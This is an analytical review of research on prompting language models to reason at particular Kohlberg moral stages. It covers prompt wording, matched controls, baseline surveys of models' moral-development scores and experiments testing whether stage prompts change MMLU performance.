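"Reason at Kohlberg's Stage 4" is the shortest stage prompt, and a model trained on many psychology textbooks will have learned both what it means and how textbooks illustrate Stage 4, usually with the Heinz dilemma. Milička and colleagues noticed something similar when they had models explain the psychology of children before playing a child, because the models were then simulating an expert who was simulating a child. A prompt that names Kohlberg may likewise make a model write like a psychologist giving an example of Stage 4, with phrases such as "maintaining social order" that someone at Stage 4 might never use.

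Those phrases let a model judge score an answer by recognising the label without examining the reason. A number such as "Stage 2 of 6" sounds like a poor result, so the model may deliberately write a weak argument. The name also doesn't specify which version of the theory the experimenter means, and Kohlberg's definition of Stage 5 changed over the years.

A plain description without the name is therefore the better main prompt, but the named version is still useful as an extra condition. If the model gives the same kinds of reasons under both, the result is less likely to depend on one choice of words. An experimenter could also label a Stage 2 description "Stage 5" to see whether the model follows the description or the label.

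### How far the instruction reaches

If a system prompt contains "Always reason as follows" and then a description of Stage 4, it is unclear how the model should answer a chemistry question. It might ignore the instruction or defer to whatever the textbook says. Some experiments deliberately pair a moral prompt with a test of something else. Kim, Hong and Kim (2026), in *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*, gave models stage prompts and then tested them on MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, to see whether the prompts affected general problem solving. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) instructs models to endorse or reject a moral theory and then gives them a test of political views.

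An experimenter who only wants moral answers at a given stage should limit the instruction to questions about what someone should do. To study other tasks, the experimenter can write a second version that explicitly covers them. If the scope is unclear and answers to chemistry questions don't change, it could be because moral reasoning doesn't influence those answers or because the model interpreted the instruction as not applying to them.

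A prompt's effect may also weaken over a long conversation. In another experiment by Huang, Pi and Mougan, one model tried to talk another out of a moral decision over up to ten turns. In the transcripts, Mistral 7B, the smallest model, seemed to stray from its assigned role as the conversations grew longer. Starting a new conversation for each dilemma avoids this problem and prevents one answer from influencing the next.

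### Wordings that change more than the stage

The most common shortcut for a Stage 4 prompt is "Obey the law", which gives the model a choice instead of a reason for choosing. People at Stage 4 can argue for Heinz's theft, but a model that has to obey the law can only argue against it. If the model gives the same answer to every dilemma, the experimenter can't tell whether it reasons at Stage 4 or Stage 1.

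Prompts for Stage 2 often describe a villain, using words such as "selfish" and "ruthless". A model given such a prompt may propose blackmail, or refuse the role because its developers trained it not to recommend harm. But a person at Stage 2 is often quite pleasant to deal with, because fair trades serve their own interests. Georg Lind's participants exaggerated when they played left-wingers and right-wingers, and a model playing an egoist may well do the same.

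At the other end, a Stage 6 prompt can easily ask the model to think harder as well as to apply a principle, as in "Think deeply and impartially about universal justice." Kim and colleagues report that prompts for more advanced stages tended to produce more "thoughtful and reflective" problem solving, often with better results. The moral perspective could explain this, but so could words such as "carefully" or "principled" if they appeared only in the high-stage prompts. Researchers can test this by asking for equal care at every stage, since a person can also think carefully about their own interests.

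Single words can also change a model's judgment. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) gave models everyday sentences that created no real obligation, with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They asked whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it expressed an obligation. In one comparison of six models, none said yes more than 4 percent of the time without these words. The average across models was 86 percent with "must" and 64 percent with "have to", which had the weakest effect of the four. The words also affected people, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating of obligation rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

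These figures probably overstate the danger. A sentence with "must" does grammatically express an obligation, so some of the models may have answered the question correctly. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, three of the models, including GPT-4o, almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. The words also made little difference in 110 cases where the model had to decide whether an obligation still applied to someone who was unable to meet it. Park and colleagues also put the words in the sentences the models were judging, whereas a stage prompt would have them in the instruction.

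If the Stage 4 prompt uses "must" five times and the Stage 2 prompt never does, some of the difference in the answers may come from that word. An easy precaution is to use such words equally often in both prompts or leave them out. "Duty" is harder to avoid at Stage 4 because it is part of the definition, but a second version of the prompt with "what the job requires" instead would show how much the answers depend on the word.

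Park and colleagues also reduced this error by giving the models four labelled examples and an instruction to explain their reasoning. The average model then classified the everyday sentences with added keywords as obligations 28 percent of the time, down from 88 percent. Some of the examples contained "must" without expressing an obligation, so the models could learn that the word alone doesn't make a sentence an obligation. Sample answers for a stage prompt could work similarly, for instance by including a Stage 2 answer that mentions rights.

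### Prompts for a workplace dilemma

The dilemma, prompts and answers that follow are the author's illustrations, and nobody has tested them on a model.

Helen is the elected staff representative at a warehouse. The staff recently voted to accept shorter hours for everyone so that nobody would lose their job. Derek, who often takes Helen's shifts when she needs a day off, tells her in confidence that he has been adding two hours a week to his timesheet since the vote. Company rules require anyone who learns of a false timesheet to report it, and the penalty is dismissal without a hearing. The company has also promised that whatever staff tell their representative will stay confidential. Should Helen report Derek?

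All the better prompts begin with the same text:

> Answer as a capable adult. Use the approach described here when a question asks what someone should do, and answer other questions as you normally would. The approach can support either choice. State your choice and explain it in about 80 words, without naming a theory.

This keeps age, scope and length the same for every stage. It also permits either answer, so the model doesn't have to guess which one the experimenter associates with the stage.

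A poor Stage 2 prompt would be "You are selfish. Do whatever benefits you most, even if other people get hurt." A model might well suggest that Helen demand half of Derek's extra pay. The prompt is also about the model's own benefit, although the decision is Helen's. A better description is:

> A choice is right when it serves the needs of the person making it or makes an even trade. Other people will look after their own needs in the same way. Weigh what the person deciding would gain or lose from each option, including favours that others may later return or withhold.

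The first sentence now includes fair exchange, and the second adds that other people have interests too, which separates Stage 2 from plain greed. The third focuses the reasoning on Helen's situation.

For Stage 4, the poor prompt is "You must always obey the law and follow the rules." It gives no reason for the rules, and here it doesn't even produce a clear answer, because one company rule requires Helen to report Derek and another promises him confidentiality. A better description is:

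> A choice is right when it fulfils the duties of a person's role in an organisation or society. Institutions depend on people keeping to their roles, but these duties sometimes conflict. Weigh how each option would affect the whole system, including the example it would set.

This wording includes the purpose of rules and allows for conflicts between them. Its last sentence also distinguishes Stage 4 from Stage 3, where Helen would think mainly about Derek and what he expects of a friend.

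A poor Stage 5 prompt might read "You are a wise moral philosopher. Reflect deeply on human rights, justice and the social contract." It supplies impressive nouns but no way to use them, and the likely result is a speech about balancing accountability with compassion. The better description leaves out both the wisdom and the nouns it can do without:

> A choice is right when it protects basic rights and keeps agreements that people made freely. Existing rules count when people had a fair say in them, and some fail that test. Weigh how each option would affect everyone's rights and welfare, including anyone the present rules serve badly.

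It covers the agreements of Stage 5A and the welfare of Stage 5B, and it gives the model a test to apply to the company's rules. Each of the three descriptions can support either choice:

| Stage | Helen should report Derek | Helen should keep his confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | If the company finds out that she knew, she could lose her own job, and nothing Derek does for her is worth that. | Derek takes her shifts when she needs a day off. If she reports him she loses that, and the company gives her nothing for it. |
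| 4 | The company can't pay people correctly unless it can trust their timesheets. If she lets one false record stand, others will expect the same. | Keeping confidences is part of a representative's job. If she breaks one, staff will stop bringing her their problems and the post will be useless. |
| 5 | The staff agreed to shorter hours on the understanding that everyone would share the loss. Derek is breaking that agreement at their expense. | Employees have a right to be heard before they lose their living. Until the company changes its rule, she should keep quiet and press for a fair hearing. |

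Before using a prompt, the experimenter can try to follow it by hand and write an answer for each side of the dilemma. If they can't write one of them, the prompt probably dictates a choice while appearing only to give a reason.

### A matched neutral control

The obvious control, the dilemma with no added instruction, is worth including, but it differs from the stage prompts in more than the stage. It is shorter, doesn't ask for a capable adult and sets no length for the answer. Levine and colleagues' minimal prompt has this problem because it asked only for a yes or no, while their other prompts told the model to think step by step. Comparing them therefore mixes the effect of the reasoning method with the effect of the amount of reasoning.

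A matched control keeps everything except the moral content. For Helen's dilemma it would begin with the same opening text as the other prompts and continue:

> A good answer addresses the question as asked and states one of the options. It weighs each option against the facts in the description, including any that seem to favor the other. Some of these facts will matter more than others.

This prompt has three sentences and 55 words, like each of the stage descriptions. It also shares their calm tone and their pattern of a standard, an observation and an instruction to weigh the options. It doesn't specify which facts matter, so the model has to supply its own moral reasons.

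If answers under this control differ from answers with no instruction, the extra text has an effect of its own, which the experimenter should not credit to any stage. A difference between the control and the Stage 4 prompt is better evidence that the Stage 4 content affected the answers.

The word "weigh" may lead a model to compare costs and benefits, just as "multiple perspectives" may have done in the experiment by Huang, Kwak and An. Because "weigh" appears in all four descriptions, it is less likely to explain a difference between them, but it could still move every answer in the same direction. A second set of prompts with "consider" in place of "weigh" would show whether it does.

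## Surveys of models given no stage instruction

A prompt that asks for Stage 2 reasoning has to change what a language model would write without it. Several research teams have measured this baseline by giving models moral dilemmas without mentioning a stage. Recent models mostly score as postconventional, but the surveys differ on how strongly, and much of the difference comes from how each team measured it.

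### Early results from the ranking test

In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay and colleagues were the first to give the test to several models. They used five of the original six stories and wrote four new ones. The sixth story asks whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller, and most of the models would not answer it. Each model received every story in 48 versions, with the considerations and the choices in different orders, in case their positions in the list affected its answers.

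GPT-3, the oldest of the seven models, often picked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever they were about. Its average P score was 29.84, close to the 30.56 that random ranking would give. GPT-4 averaged 55.68, within the range of 53 to 63 that Tanmay and colleagues cite for graduate students. The other five models scored between these two, and the researchers compare them to college students and average adults.

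Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, repeated the test with three of the models in six languages. The English scores, which they list by story, were uneven. GPT-4 had a P score of 87 on a story about whether a principal should stop a student newspaper, but only 31 on one about whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life.

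The separate scores show no sign that familiarity with the old stories raised the models' results. If models did well because they had read so much about Heinz, they should score higher on the old stories than on the new ones. GPT-4 averaged 55.6 on the five old stories and 55.8 on the four new ones, ChatGPT 39.6 and 58.7, and Llama2-Chat 38.4 and 62.0. The increases may not mean much, because the new stories offer slightly more postconventional considerations to choose from and Tanmay's team assigned the stages to them without outside scorers.

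For the other languages, Khandelwal and colleagues used machine translation and asked native speakers to check the results. These are the average P scores:

| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT | 48.1 | 51.2 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama2-Chat | 48.9 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 30.3 | not tested |

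ChatGPT's rankings in Hindi leaned towards personal interest, but this does not show that it reasons at a lower stage in that language. Its P score was below the level of random ranking, so it may have understood the task poorly. Llama2-Chat sometimes replied in English to questions in Swahili or Chinese. The researchers suspect that the models' training data contained too little Hindi and Swahili for them to reason well in those languages. Anyone who writes a stage prompt in another language therefore needs a new baseline in that language, and a way to tell low-stage reasoning from a poor understanding of the task.

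### Four later chatbots on the DIT-2

Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave the revised test to four chatbots, ten times each, in the last week of August 2025. The table shows the average scores, each followed by the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Chatbot | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | P score | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 ± 1.1 | 16.4 ± 1.5 | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 65.8 ± 1.5 |
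| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 ± 2.5 | 20.0 ± 2.0 | 57.6 ± 1.1 | 58.7 ± 2.2 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 ± 3.3 | 21.8 ± 3.4 | 59.4 ± 2.9 | 57.9 ± 1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 ± 1.3 | 21.4 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 1.3 | 64.3 ± 2.0 |

All four chatbots had higher N2 scores than the graduate and professional students in the 1999 study, who averaged 53.3. In every run, the test placed them in its highest category, for people who clearly prefer postconventional considerations. Each chatbot's three schema scores add up to 100, so it seems that none of them gave any ranking points to the items that sound impressive but are meaningless. Their high scores therefore don't come only from a preference for lofty wording, at least not one crude enough for those items to detect.

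ChatGPT 5 had a higher P score than ChatGPT 4o, but Claude 4.1 had a lower one than Claude 4. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent adjustments to Claude 4.1 may have interfered with its reasoning, but they did not test this. In their discussion, they write that ChatGPT 5 scored higher than both Claude models on personal interest, but their table shows it had the lowest score of all the models.

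The standard deviations are small enough that if a stage prompt lowered a chatbot's P score by ten points, the change would be far larger than the usual variation between runs. However, Han and Chua used the same wording every time and do not mention shuffling the considerations, which Tanmay's team did. A chatbot's score might vary more if the order changed.

These scores leave room for a prompt to raise or lower them. Even ChatGPT 5 gave more than a third of its ranking points to considerations below the postconventional level.

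### Thirteen models answering in their own words

Models have less room to move upwards when they write their own answers. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, published in March 2026, Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas: Heinz's theft, the runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The models ranged from about 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count measures a model's size.

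Each model answered every dilemma three times under each of three prompts. One prompt only asked for a response, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third gave it the role of a moral philosopher. A model judge then assigned each answer to a stage, gave its confidence and explained the decision. The researchers tried three different judges, whose average ratings were close, from 5.35 to 5.47.

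Kasat and colleagues compared the results with what they call typical human figures:

| Stage | Share of model answers | Human figures used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 together account for 86 percent of the models' answers. Larger models tended to score higher, but the effect was small, and the lowest average for any model was 5.00. Averages also varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley dilemma. The three prompts gave averages between 5.20 and 5.61, with no statistically significant difference.

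Both this survey and Han and Chua's tested GPT-4o. It gave 59 percent of its ranking points to postconventional considerations, while its written answers averaged Stage 5.22. People usually show the opposite pattern, because they recognise Stage 5 considerations more easily than they produce Stage 5 reasons. One explanation is that models are exceptionally good at producing this kind of prose. Another, which could also be true, is that model judges score more generously than Kohlberg's scorers, who had to find a match in the manual for each separate reason.

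### Moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues favour an explanation they call moral ventriloquism. Training on people's preferences tends to reward answers that mention rights, dignity and avoiding harm. According to this explanation, models learn to use such language for moral questions without acquiring the reasoning it normally expresses.

The researchers argue that if models had really developed moral reasoning, their stages would rise with size, respond to prompting, vary between dilemmas and come to resemble the human distribution. They found little of this. They also found that models trained heavily on human preferences, even small ones, used a richer moral vocabulary than models specialised in writing code.

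They consider moral decoupling their most direct evidence. This is their term for when a model defends its choice with Stage 5 or 6 reasons but chooses an action that fits Stage 3 or 4. Reasons and actions were broadly aligned in most models. The mismatch was greatest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, both of which had extra training in reasoning. Because the mismatch appeared under all three prompts, the researchers think that it comes from training and that better prompts are unlikely to remove it.

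The scores show that models write in postconventional language, but not whether any corresponding reasoning lies behind it. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis and acknowledge that settling it would require evidence about what happens inside the models.

### Does the evidence support the ventriloquism reading?

The argument from decoupling is the weakest part of the case because it assigns stages to actions, and people at nearly every stage can defend either side of a dilemma. The paper's charts count breaking a rule as the principled choice. A model that keeps a promise because both people freely agreed to it could then look inconsistent, even though that is a standard Stage 5 reason.

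A model's argument can contradict its conclusion, for example when it argues that life outweighs property but concludes that Heinz must not steal. This would be strong evidence that the stated reasons do not determine the conclusion. To find such cases, researchers would have to compare each argument with its conclusion.

The same charts are evidence against the claim that models ignore the details of a problem. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed it in the doctor dilemma. Their choices depended on the dilemma, even though their stages hardly changed.

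Kasat and colleagues base their claim about rigid reasoning on the intraclass correlation, which measures how consistent scores are across repeated measurements. They report values above .90 for every model and contrast these with much lower values for people. But in the calculation they describe, the models are the subjects and the dilemmas are the raters. That would produce one value for the whole group, measuring how consistent the differences between models are across dilemmas. It could not show that any particular model gives the same answer on every dilemma. One of their chart captions also calls DeepSeek V3.1's value "notably low", which contradicts the claim that every model's value is above .90.

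Kohlberg expected people to be consistent, and most of his participants stayed within neighbouring stages. A model that always answers at Stage 5 or 6 does the same, so its consistency is not necessarily a sign of imitation.

The human figures are also doubtful. All of them are multiples of five, and they include 5 percent at Stage 6, which the interview manual no longer scores. The paper cites Awad and colleagues' 2018 Moral Machine experiment as a source for them. That experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash and recorded their choices, but it did not score their reasons by Kohlberg's stages.

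A better baseline would probably not remove the difference between models and people. Stage 5 never went much above 10 percent in Kohlberg's twenty-year study, so 86 percent at Stages 5 and 6 would still be very unusual. But trained scorers assessed Kohlberg's participants after long interviews, while model judges scored the models' written answers. For a fair comparison, the same judges would also score human answers to the same six dilemmas, without knowing which answers came from people. Until someone does this, we can't know how much of the difference comes from the judges.

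Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. The researchers measured how far each model's distribution was from the human one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. One chart gives a range from about 0.20 to 0.76, while another shows every model above 0.60. The table of stages puts 10 percent of all answers at Stage 4, but in a chart of individual models, only Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o have any Stage 4 answers, about 11 percent each, which would be less than 2 percent of the total. Both the table and the chart of individual models show mostly postconventional answers, but the exact divergences and percentages are unreliable.

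The researchers are concerned that their argument may be circular. Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the values that developers train models to express, so a high score might only show that the scoring system and the training reward the same language. The judges had similar training and may also give that language high scores.

Their main answer is that Qwen3-30B Coder, a model specialised in programming, had less of this training and reached lower stages. Their own table doesn't show lower stages. The coding model averaged 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1 and higher than six other models, including GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B, a general model of nearly the same size from the same family, averaged 5.00. The coding model did use a sparser moral vocabulary, but reaching Stage 5 without the rich language is evidence against the idea that the language produces the score.

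Kasat and colleagues also conclude from the three prompts that "Post-conventional reasoning is baked in, not prompted out." But none of the prompts called for lower-stage reasoning. Two don't request any stage, and the third, a philosopher role, points towards the top of the scale, where the answers already were. The result suggests that a Stage 5 prompt may have little visible effect on free answers, but it leaves open whether a clear description of Stage 2 would lower their stage.

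The lack of a developmental path is not good evidence that models fail to understand Stage 5 arguments either. A large model is not an older version of a small one, and even a model that fully understood those arguments would not have worked through the earlier stages.

The survey suggests that models usually write postconventional answers to famous dilemmas when nobody asks for another stage. Moral ventriloquism is a plausible explanation, but most of the results would also fit a model that had learned to reason at Stage 5 from text. The researchers propose a better test using pairs of dilemmas where the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the action that logically follows. A model that had learned only the rhetoric should get these wrong much more often than one that follows its own argument.

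### Asking models to place themselves

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) surveyed eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models short descriptions of Kohlberg's stages and asked what percentage of their difficult moral decisions fell at each one. The models placed most of their own decisions at Stages 5 and 6 and spread human reasoning more broadly across the six stages.

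A model asked for these percentages normally has no record of the decisions it made for other users, so it has to construct a plausible answer instead of counting. The descriptions also make it obvious which stages sound best. Neuman and colleagues therefore treat the percentages as self-description, not as a measurement of development. They think the answers give an idealised picture of the models, perhaps because the models are so familiar with the language of rights and universal principles.

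They recommend comparing a model's description of itself with its behaviour on other tasks, and their own study allows a small comparison of this kind. They gave the models a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Six models chose betrayal immediately, a seventh switched to it after correcting its reading of the payoffs, and the eighth declined to choose. Most of the seven responses that chose betrayal justified it as the better choice for the individual player, which sounds closer to Stage 2 than to Stage 5.

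This shows that a model's description of its moral reasoning is a poor guide to the reasons it will give in a particular case. An experimenter therefore can't check a Stage 3 prompt by asking the model whether it is at Stage 3. The models' self-descriptions weren't necessarily false, because the models may have treated the game as a strategy puzzle.

### One model with several starting points

Human raters don't always find the postconventional pattern that the model judges found. In *EMNLP*, 14 models played a teacher facing 88 school dilemmas, such as whether to keep a student's secret when the rules require a report. Nine human experts voted on whether each answer was preconventional, conventional or postconventional. The researchers turned the votes into a score from 1 to 3, where 2 is the conventional level.

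In English, nine models scored between 2.53 and 2.81, so most of their answers were postconventional. The other five scored almost exactly 2. When these five answered in Chinese, their scores rose to between 2.84 and 2.93, while the scores of the other nine changed by no more than 0.13.

The researchers attribute the increases to cultural norms in the training data, since all five models came from Chinese developers. But other Chinese models hardly changed. Qwen2.5-32B went from 2.74 in English to 2.72 in Chinese, although both the smaller and the larger Qwen2.5 models rose by more than 0.8. A difference in how the team collected or rated the answers could also explain such a sharp split within one family. The results probably also contain at least one copying mistake, because Qwen3-235B without its reasoning mode has identical scores in both languages for all five types of dilemma.

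DeepSeek-R1's results varied widely with the method used. Its free answers in Kasat's survey averaged Stage 5.33. In the teacher role, it scored higher in Chinese (2.92) than in English (1.97). The order was reversed on the Defining Issues Test, where *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports scores of 29 in Chinese and 35 in English, both around the level of random ranking.

The three teams used different dilemmas and may have used different versions of the model, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. But the differences make it risky to use a baseline from one survey in another experiment. If a researcher gave DeepSeek-R1 a Stage 4 prompt in English, the model's free answers to Kasat's dilemmas would have to drop by more than a stage for the prompt to succeed, while its answers as a teacher might already be at the right level without the prompt.

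## Experiments that instruct a model to reason at a stage

In July 2026, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Kim, Hong and Kim presented an experiment in which they gave language models stage prompts and then tested them on an exam. Researchers had usually studied the morality of models through ethical dilemmas. Kim, Hong and Kim asked whether a model's morality also affects how it solves ordinary problems, as may happen in people.

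### Stage prompts before an exam

The researchers defined moral conditions from Kohlberg's stages and wrote prompts to elicit answers that fit each one. They then gave the prompted models the Defining Issues Test to check that the answers matched the intended condition. Finally, they tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics.

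The middle step matters because the ranking test can detect a Stage 2 prompt that had no effect. If a model ranks the same considerations highest with and without the prompt, we can't learn anything about Stage 2 from a change in its exam results. However, the test can't distinguish Stage 2 from Stage 3.

Kim and colleagues report that the moral perspective in the prompt changed both the models' answers to general questions and their internal representations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). Prompts for more advanced stages tended to produce more reflective and often better problem solving. The researchers conclude that morality shapes how a model behaves and thinks, and is more than a means of keeping it safe.

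Almost any text placed before a question can change a model's answer, so it is not surprising that the prompts changed some answers. It is harder to explain why a model would answer a chemistry question better after reading about basic rights, which have nothing to do with chemistry. The stage itself might help. A person at Stage 5 steps back from the existing rules and asks what they are for, and a model that imitates this habit might check its first answer more carefully. But high-stage and low-stage prompts can easily differ in other ways that affect exam results.

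### When the wording asks for reflection

A high-stage prompt can easily instruct a model to think more carefully as well as to take a different moral perspective. The extra thought could improve the model's score on a physics question even if that thought has nothing to do with morality.

In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) measured the effect of simply asking models to reason about moral questions. They tested 12 open-source models on four sets of moral problems, in which the model chooses between two judgements. In the simplest condition, the model gave only its choice. In another, it explained its reasoning before choosing, with no guidance about what to consider.

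A third condition added a moral framework. To choose one, the researchers tested all 32 pairings of four value systems with eight ethical theories on two of the models. The best pair was the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten universal values, such as security and self-direction, and Gilligan's ethic of care. In a fourth condition, first-principles reasoning, the researchers told the model to reason from basic definitions and truths to a conclusion, without giving it an ethical theory.

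| Prompt | Gain in accuracy over giving only a choice |
|---|---|
| Explain the reasoning, then choose | 3.6 points |
| Schwartz's values with care ethics | 3.7 points |
| First-principles reasoning | 7.3 points |

All three gains were statistically significant, and the largest came from the prompt with no moral theory in it. The moral framework did only 0.1 points better than the plain request to reason, even though it was the best of 32 pairs. The average accuracy of those pairs ranged only from about 59 to 63 percent, so the choice of framework made little difference.

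An example from Chakraborty and colleagues helps explain why. Someone rejects a job offer at the last minute, and the model has to decide whether the value "right to work" supports or opposes this. The answer key lists "support." An 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose "oppose" when it gave only a choice. It chose "oppose" again when it reasoned freely, because it focused on the employer's position. Under the first-principles prompt, it began by defining the right to work and concluded that the right concerns the freedom to choose a job, whatever the timing. The prompt helped the model answer the question it was asked. Many exam questions also depend on a definition, so a similar instruction could help there too.

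The researchers believe their results confirm that the structure of the prompt is central to moral decision-making, because their statistical model explains over 92 percent of the variation in accuracy. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model also accounts for which language model answered and which set of problems it faced, and these probably explain much of the variation. The paper is also inconsistent about which models benefited more. It says in one place that small and medium-sized models gained disproportionately and in another that larger ones gained more.

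Still, the comparison between the second and third conditions is the best available reason to doubt that a prompt's moral content raises accuracy. If the high-stage prompts in the MMLU experiment asked for more thought than the low-stage ones, we should expect accuracy to differ by a few points even if the stages have no effect. Asking for more thought doesn't necessarily change the stage of a model's answers either. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, telling models to reason step by step had no significant effect on stage.

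### Length, and the harm a low-stage prompt can do

Prompts for later stages also tend to be longer, because a social contract takes more words to describe than punishment does. It is hard to predict whether the extra length of a Stage 5 prompt would help by giving the model more information or hurt by distracting it from the exam. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 prompt styles across four model families, using tests of moral judgement and of resistance to harmful requests. Short prompts built around examples did better than complex instructions with several reasoning steps.

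A difference between Stage 1 and Stage 5 could also arise entirely because the Stage 1 prompt makes answers worse, without the Stage 5 prompt improving them. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave models personas before asking them difficult academic questions. A world-class physics expert persona did not reliably improve accuracy, but layperson, young child and toddler personas often reduced it. According to Wharton's summary of the research, *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, the toddler prompt consistently reduced accuracy, while the effect of the layperson prompt depended on the model.

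A stage prompt could have this effect without mentioning a child. People with more education tend to score higher on postconventional reasoning, and a model trained on human writing may have learned this correlation. It may then treat a crude description of Stage 1 as a sign that the speaker knows little, and answer the chemistry question as that speaker would. If so, accuracy should fall under low-stage prompts but hardly rise under high-stage ones, since expert personas didn't reliably improve it. This is an inference from persona experiments, and nobody has shown that it happens with Kohlberg's stages.

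The damage may also be greatest in the models that follow the prompt best. In its coverage of a study of personas, the trade publication Search Engine Journal writes that models with more training in following instructions are easier to steer but lose the most factual accuracy. If the models whose Defining Issues Test scores fell most under a Stage 1 prompt also did worst on the exam, both results could come from a strong tendency to play the assigned part, rather than the lower stage causing the poor exam results.

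Some researchers would regard any change in chemistry scores as a fault. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a persona who is an expert in the subject should do better than other personas, that results should match the persona's attributes, and that irrelevant attributes should make no difference. A view about the social contract seems irrelevant to chemistry. By this standard, a model whose chemistry scores improve after it reads about rights is too sensitive to its prompt, though users may not mind the improvement.

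### The moral questions inside MMLU

MMLU is a general exam, but some of its subjects are about morality. Stanford AIMS Lab's pages list 14,042 questions for the whole exam (*MMLU*), 895 for *MMLU Moral Scenarios*, 346 for *MMLU Moral Disputes* and 100 for *MMLU Business Ethics*. Together these three subjects have 1,341 questions, or 9.5 percent of the exam.

This could easily account for a small overall improvement, such as half a point, but couldn't account for a large one, such as five points. If a stage prompt helped only on the three moral subjects, accuracy there would have to rise by about 10.5 points to raise the overall score by one point. If the researchers averaged the 57 subjects equally instead of weighting every question equally, it would have to rise by 19 points.

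Even an improvement on these subjects may have little to do with moral understanding. Each Moral Scenarios question describes two situations, and each answer option combines a verdict on both. Corey Morris, in *MMLU's Moral Scenarios benchmark doesn't measure what you think it measures*, gave models one situation at a time and found that accuracy was 37 percent better. The answer format accounted for most of the difference. Morris later tested several Gemini models and still found a large gap in three older ones. The gap had mostly closed in Gemini 2.5 Flash, especially with its reasoning mode on.

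A prompt that makes a model reason for longer might therefore help it keep track of two verdicts at once, or make it worse at doing so. *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Research's review of the field, includes a 2023 result by Ma and colleagues in which asking a model to reason step by step lowered accuracy on Moral Scenarios by 4 percent. Since the effect seems to vary between models, it is safest to report these three subjects separately and base any claim about general problem solving on the other 12,701 questions.

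### What a change inside the model means

The changes in internal representations do not by themselves show that a stage prompt affects how a model thinks about moral questions. A model's internal representation of any question, even one about chemistry, depends partly on the text before it, so any two different prompts will produce different representations. To connect the changes to moral reasoning, researchers have to show that they depend on the stage and not just the wording.

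In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model 54 moral prompts, including role-playing scenarios and versions of the trolley problem. They used an interpretability tool to examine which internal features, roughly the concepts that a model's activity corresponds to, became active. The features tended to reflect the prompt's vocabulary. So a Stage 4 prompt that mentions institutions could well activate features for institutions during a chemistry question without affecting how the model solves it. This was an exploratory study of one model, and larger models may behave differently.

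One way to test whether a model's activations reflect a prompt's stage or its wording is to write two Stage 4 prompts with as few words in common as possible, and a Stage 2 prompt that shares much of its vocabulary with one of them. If the activations for the two Stage 4 prompts resemble each other more than they resemble those for the Stage 2 prompt, the stage explains the similarity better than the wording does.

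The endorse-or-reject prompts in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* suggest another approach, because the two versions can ask for opposite outlooks in almost the same words. A researcher could similarly ask a model to reject the reasons in a Stage 4 description. If the model's exam results and internal numbers changed in the same way as under the original prompt, the vocabulary would probably be responsible.

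### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

An experiment can distinguish the effect of a stage from the effect of reflective wording by varying them independently. Each stage, along with a neutral control of the same length, would have one prompt that asks the model to think carefully and one that doesn't. The percentages below are invented to show what accuracy would look like if only the stage or only the wording affected it.

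| Prompt | Stage 5 helps | Asking for reflection helps | Stage 2 does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Neutral, with reflection | 80 | 83 | 80 |
| Stage 2 | 80 | 80 | 77 |
| Stage 2, with reflection | 80 | 83 | 77 |
| Stage 5 | 83 | 80 | 80 |
| Stage 5, with reflection | 83 | 83 | 80 |

If an experimenter had only the plain Stage 2 prompt and the reflective Stage 5 prompt, Stage 5 would score three points higher in every column, and the result would not show why. With all six prompts, the three explanations produce different patterns. More than one may be true, in which case the effects would add up or interact.

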